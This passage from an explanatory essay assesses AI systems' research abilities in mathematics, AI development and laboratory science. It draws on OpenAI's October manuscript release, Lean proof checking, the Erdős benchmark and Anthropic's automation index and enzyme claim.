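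OpenAI released two more results with Astra, both about prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but mathematicians have known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently cut this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. That wording leaves unclear how much of the proof came from people, one of the factors the Erdős benchmark was designed to control. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

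### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. They came from an unreleased model that the company had started training only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions cover roughly 6% of them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the true rate may be higher.

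The results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. But failed attempts also cost money. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the total comes to about 11 times that amount per published result.

One of the most important manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Those whose position is in doubt all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region along each edge. The new 199-page proof rules them out across an eighth of the strip's width on each side. This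 falls well short of the full hypothesis, but the mathematician Frank Calegari called it a very strong result that nobody had expected without a proof of the whole thing. The proof didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the three-hour average doesn't apply to it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures by 29 October, many of them through this release. All 68 had been open in August. That 25% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 3%, because OpenAI set its own budget and its model is newer. But it is hard to argue that the model only repeats what it has read, because it had no existing solutions to these problems to draw on.

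### What a proof checker can settle

Most of the Erdős solutions are easy to trust because the agents had to write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The benchmark's checker runs where the agent can't tamper with it and accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact conjecture, with no extra assumptions. A wrong argument can pass only if the checker has a fault, though an agent with a correct argument will still fail if it can't translate that argument into Lean.

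This changes how useful an unreliable agent is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mathematician would need four months and $30,000 to solve a problem, while an agent's attempt costs $300. If checking is free and perfect, the formula from the school's timetable makes delegating worthwhile whenever the agent succeeds more than 1% of the time, so Astra's 3% would be more than enough. An agent that got 3% of potato studies right would be useless, because nobody could tell the good study from the 32 or so bad ones without repeating the work.

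Mathematics also suits AI agents because its questions have exact statements, the work needs no laboratory, and a failed attempt does no harm. An agent can try again within the hour, whereas a plant scientist has to wait for the next harvest.

However, Lean checks only what someone has translated into its language. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third for the original release. Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of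 the results to be right or repairable, but that he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a valid Lean proof might prove the wrong statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier batch of ten results that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Nobody had confirmed this for the collection as a whole when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release. The check is easiest for the result on the zeta function, whose statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, and someone has already replicated that check.

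In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the result is probably correct, but the paper may not correctly explain why.

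The other concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound. Five outside physicists spent about two weeks on the proof, confirmed that its roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, and accepted the result on 10 November. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. The physicists could judge whether the proof was correct without fully understanding it, which would hardly be possible in any other science.

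The unchecked share may shrink quickly. In September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November the company said they could do it in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine also describes how the start-up Axiom Math translated a huge body of work on the classification of finite groups, a kind of algebraic structure. The start-up found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, so mathematicians' own work contains mistakes too.

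### Papers that experts can't read

The writing in OpenAI's manuscripts looks worse than the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less harsh, and thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

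A correct but ugly proof is enough for an engineer who needs only the theorem, but mathematicians use proofs mainly for the methods in them. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, says the field expects an author to understand the argument, to have verified it and to take responsibility for it. A proof produced by a model may have no one who meets those conditions.

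In practice, people complete the work that AI agents begin. While trying to understand Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. Anyone who wants to build on the result will probably start from his version.

Still, the October release is weak evidence that models can't write mathematics well. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers, and may have put little effort into the prose. GDPval's graders often preferred agents' documents to those of experienced professionals. A researcher could test how well models explain mathematics by asking one to rewrite 20 of the proofs for specialists, then checking whether the specialists can explain each proof's main idea to a colleague.

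### Who thought of the questions

People chose every question in the Erdős benchmark, and choosing well took a lot of knowledge. Bloom points out that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to familiar methods. A mathematician who always picked such problems would publish steadily but have little influence.

It is less clear who posed the questions in the October release. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed those questions. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked.

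If they are right, models can produce questions that experts find surprising and worth answering, but that doesn't show that models can pick out such questions in advance. If a model poses thousands of questions and the company publishes the ones that turned out to be solvable and interesting, most of the selecting happens after the answers are known. The plant scientist has to select beforehand, because she can run only one study this winter. A fair test would be to collect 50 questions from a model before anyone tries to solve them, mix them with 50 from working mathematicians, and ask experts which they would most like answered.

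The boundary between stages is also blurred in mathematics. A long proof rests on lemmas, intermediate statements that the author has to think of before proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the crucial lemmas than to prove them. A model that writes a 199-page proof without human guidance must have found many lemmas by itself, so it has done much of the design as well as the execution, though it may not have decided that the zeta function was worth studying.

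### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI research is the next most favourable field for agents. Its experiments run on a computer, often within hours, and many produce a score. But no program can confirm that an experiment answers the question its designer had in mind.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". By this definition, the intern doesn't choose questions, and a person has done part of the design before it starts. The definition doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed.

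Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks on their own, people and agents together completed at least 70%. Supervision would then have at least doubled the agents' success rate. That would make the agents very useful assistants, but much of their success would be due to their supervisors.

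Naam, who estimated the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks at about 16 minutes, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the company's data. He reads its results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores have risen sharply. He and OpenAI may still agree on the facts, since an agent can finish some tasks that take days, with help, and be unreliable at tasks that take half an hour. That unreliability will matter less to a laboratory that can check and repeat the work than to one that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

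Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. Its headline figure, the share that Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means a level of automation called AL4, at which people still supervise Claude's work, though the word suggests someone who decides what a team will do.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as raters. Models can rate work too generously, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. If Anthropic's raters were as generous in both months as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, which accepted nearly three times as many projects as people did, the true share in August would be closer to 9%. The rise since February would still be large. Researchers could settle this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. They would also need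 to say whether they were counting tasks or hours, since the two measures produced such different results for the bus company's programmer.

The best independent evidence is limited to two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers assessed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

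Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question in a different way. Astra and Opus 5.5 came out later and might do better. The cases are still informative because they distinguish stages of research that companies' figures tend to combine. People had supplied the questions and the agents could do the engineering, so the agents failed either at deciding what to build and test or at recognising whether the results were good enough. This is consistent with what METR's staff concluded about the tests that models designed for them.

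### The enzyme system

Laboratory science is harder still for an agent, because someone has to handle the samples. Models take the usual science tests on a computer, and even there progress is uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for Sol, but 60.3% on LifeSciBench, compared with 59.9% for Sol.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped, but they suggest very different things about what Claude can do.

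Suppose a plant scientist gives an agent four years of records on a potato disease, and it names the cause as a fungus that enters through bruises. If her records already pointed to that fungus, the agent saved her an afternoon of reading. If she had been blaming the soil, it found something she had missed. An announcement that the agent "helped discover" the cause would be accurate in both cases.

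Running the same model several more times, with and without the group's findings, would show whether it could have replaced the group or only worked with it, which is what matters for the claim that agents are researchers. If the model never found the enzyme system without the findings, they were necessary. The model's contribution might have been necessary too, and when a result needs both, it makes no sense to give one side 60% of the credit.

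Mathematicians have had the same dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The Erdős benchmark reduces this problem by cutting agents off from the internet and giving them an offline library of papers that ends in 2022, but it is still hard to trace what a model learned in training.

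### Making a discovery and doing the job

Finding results that no human had found is a poor test of whether an AI system can do a researcher's job, though people who say that AI systems are already researchers usually cite such results. AI systems have produced them, at least in mathematics, but most good researchers never solve a famous open problem. A researcher studying stored potatoes, for example, might find out that the ones by the door stayed cooler, repeat the study the next winter and give farmers better advice about digging.

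A system can also make discoveries without a researcher's judgement if it attempts enough problems. Someone who can finish perhaps a dozen projects in ten years has to be good at choosing them and at abandoning the hopeless ones early. A model that attempts 4,000 problems, with a computer to check many of the answers, needs much less of that skill. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, says the method Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," he told the reporter. On his account, mathematics had too few people able and willing to carry the plan through, and agents can now supply that kind of labour in quantity.

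In the output sense, the claim holds for mathematical work on well-stated problems, where the best systems do things that very few professionals can. Checking whether a proof is correct is also becoming automatic, but people still have to judge whether it matters. In AI research the claim holds for much of the engineering, usually with help, but the little independent evidence about design and judgement is negative. The enzyme dispute doesn't settle whether the claim holds for any stage of laboratory science. There has been no controlled test in any of these fields in which a system had to find its own question.

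Organisers could run such a test by giving ten agents and ten doctoral students the same field, the same budget and one year, without telling them what to study. Technicians would dig, weigh and store potatoes for all 20, following instructions but offering no advice. Plant scientists who didn't know which reports came from agents would then decide which projects were worth doing.
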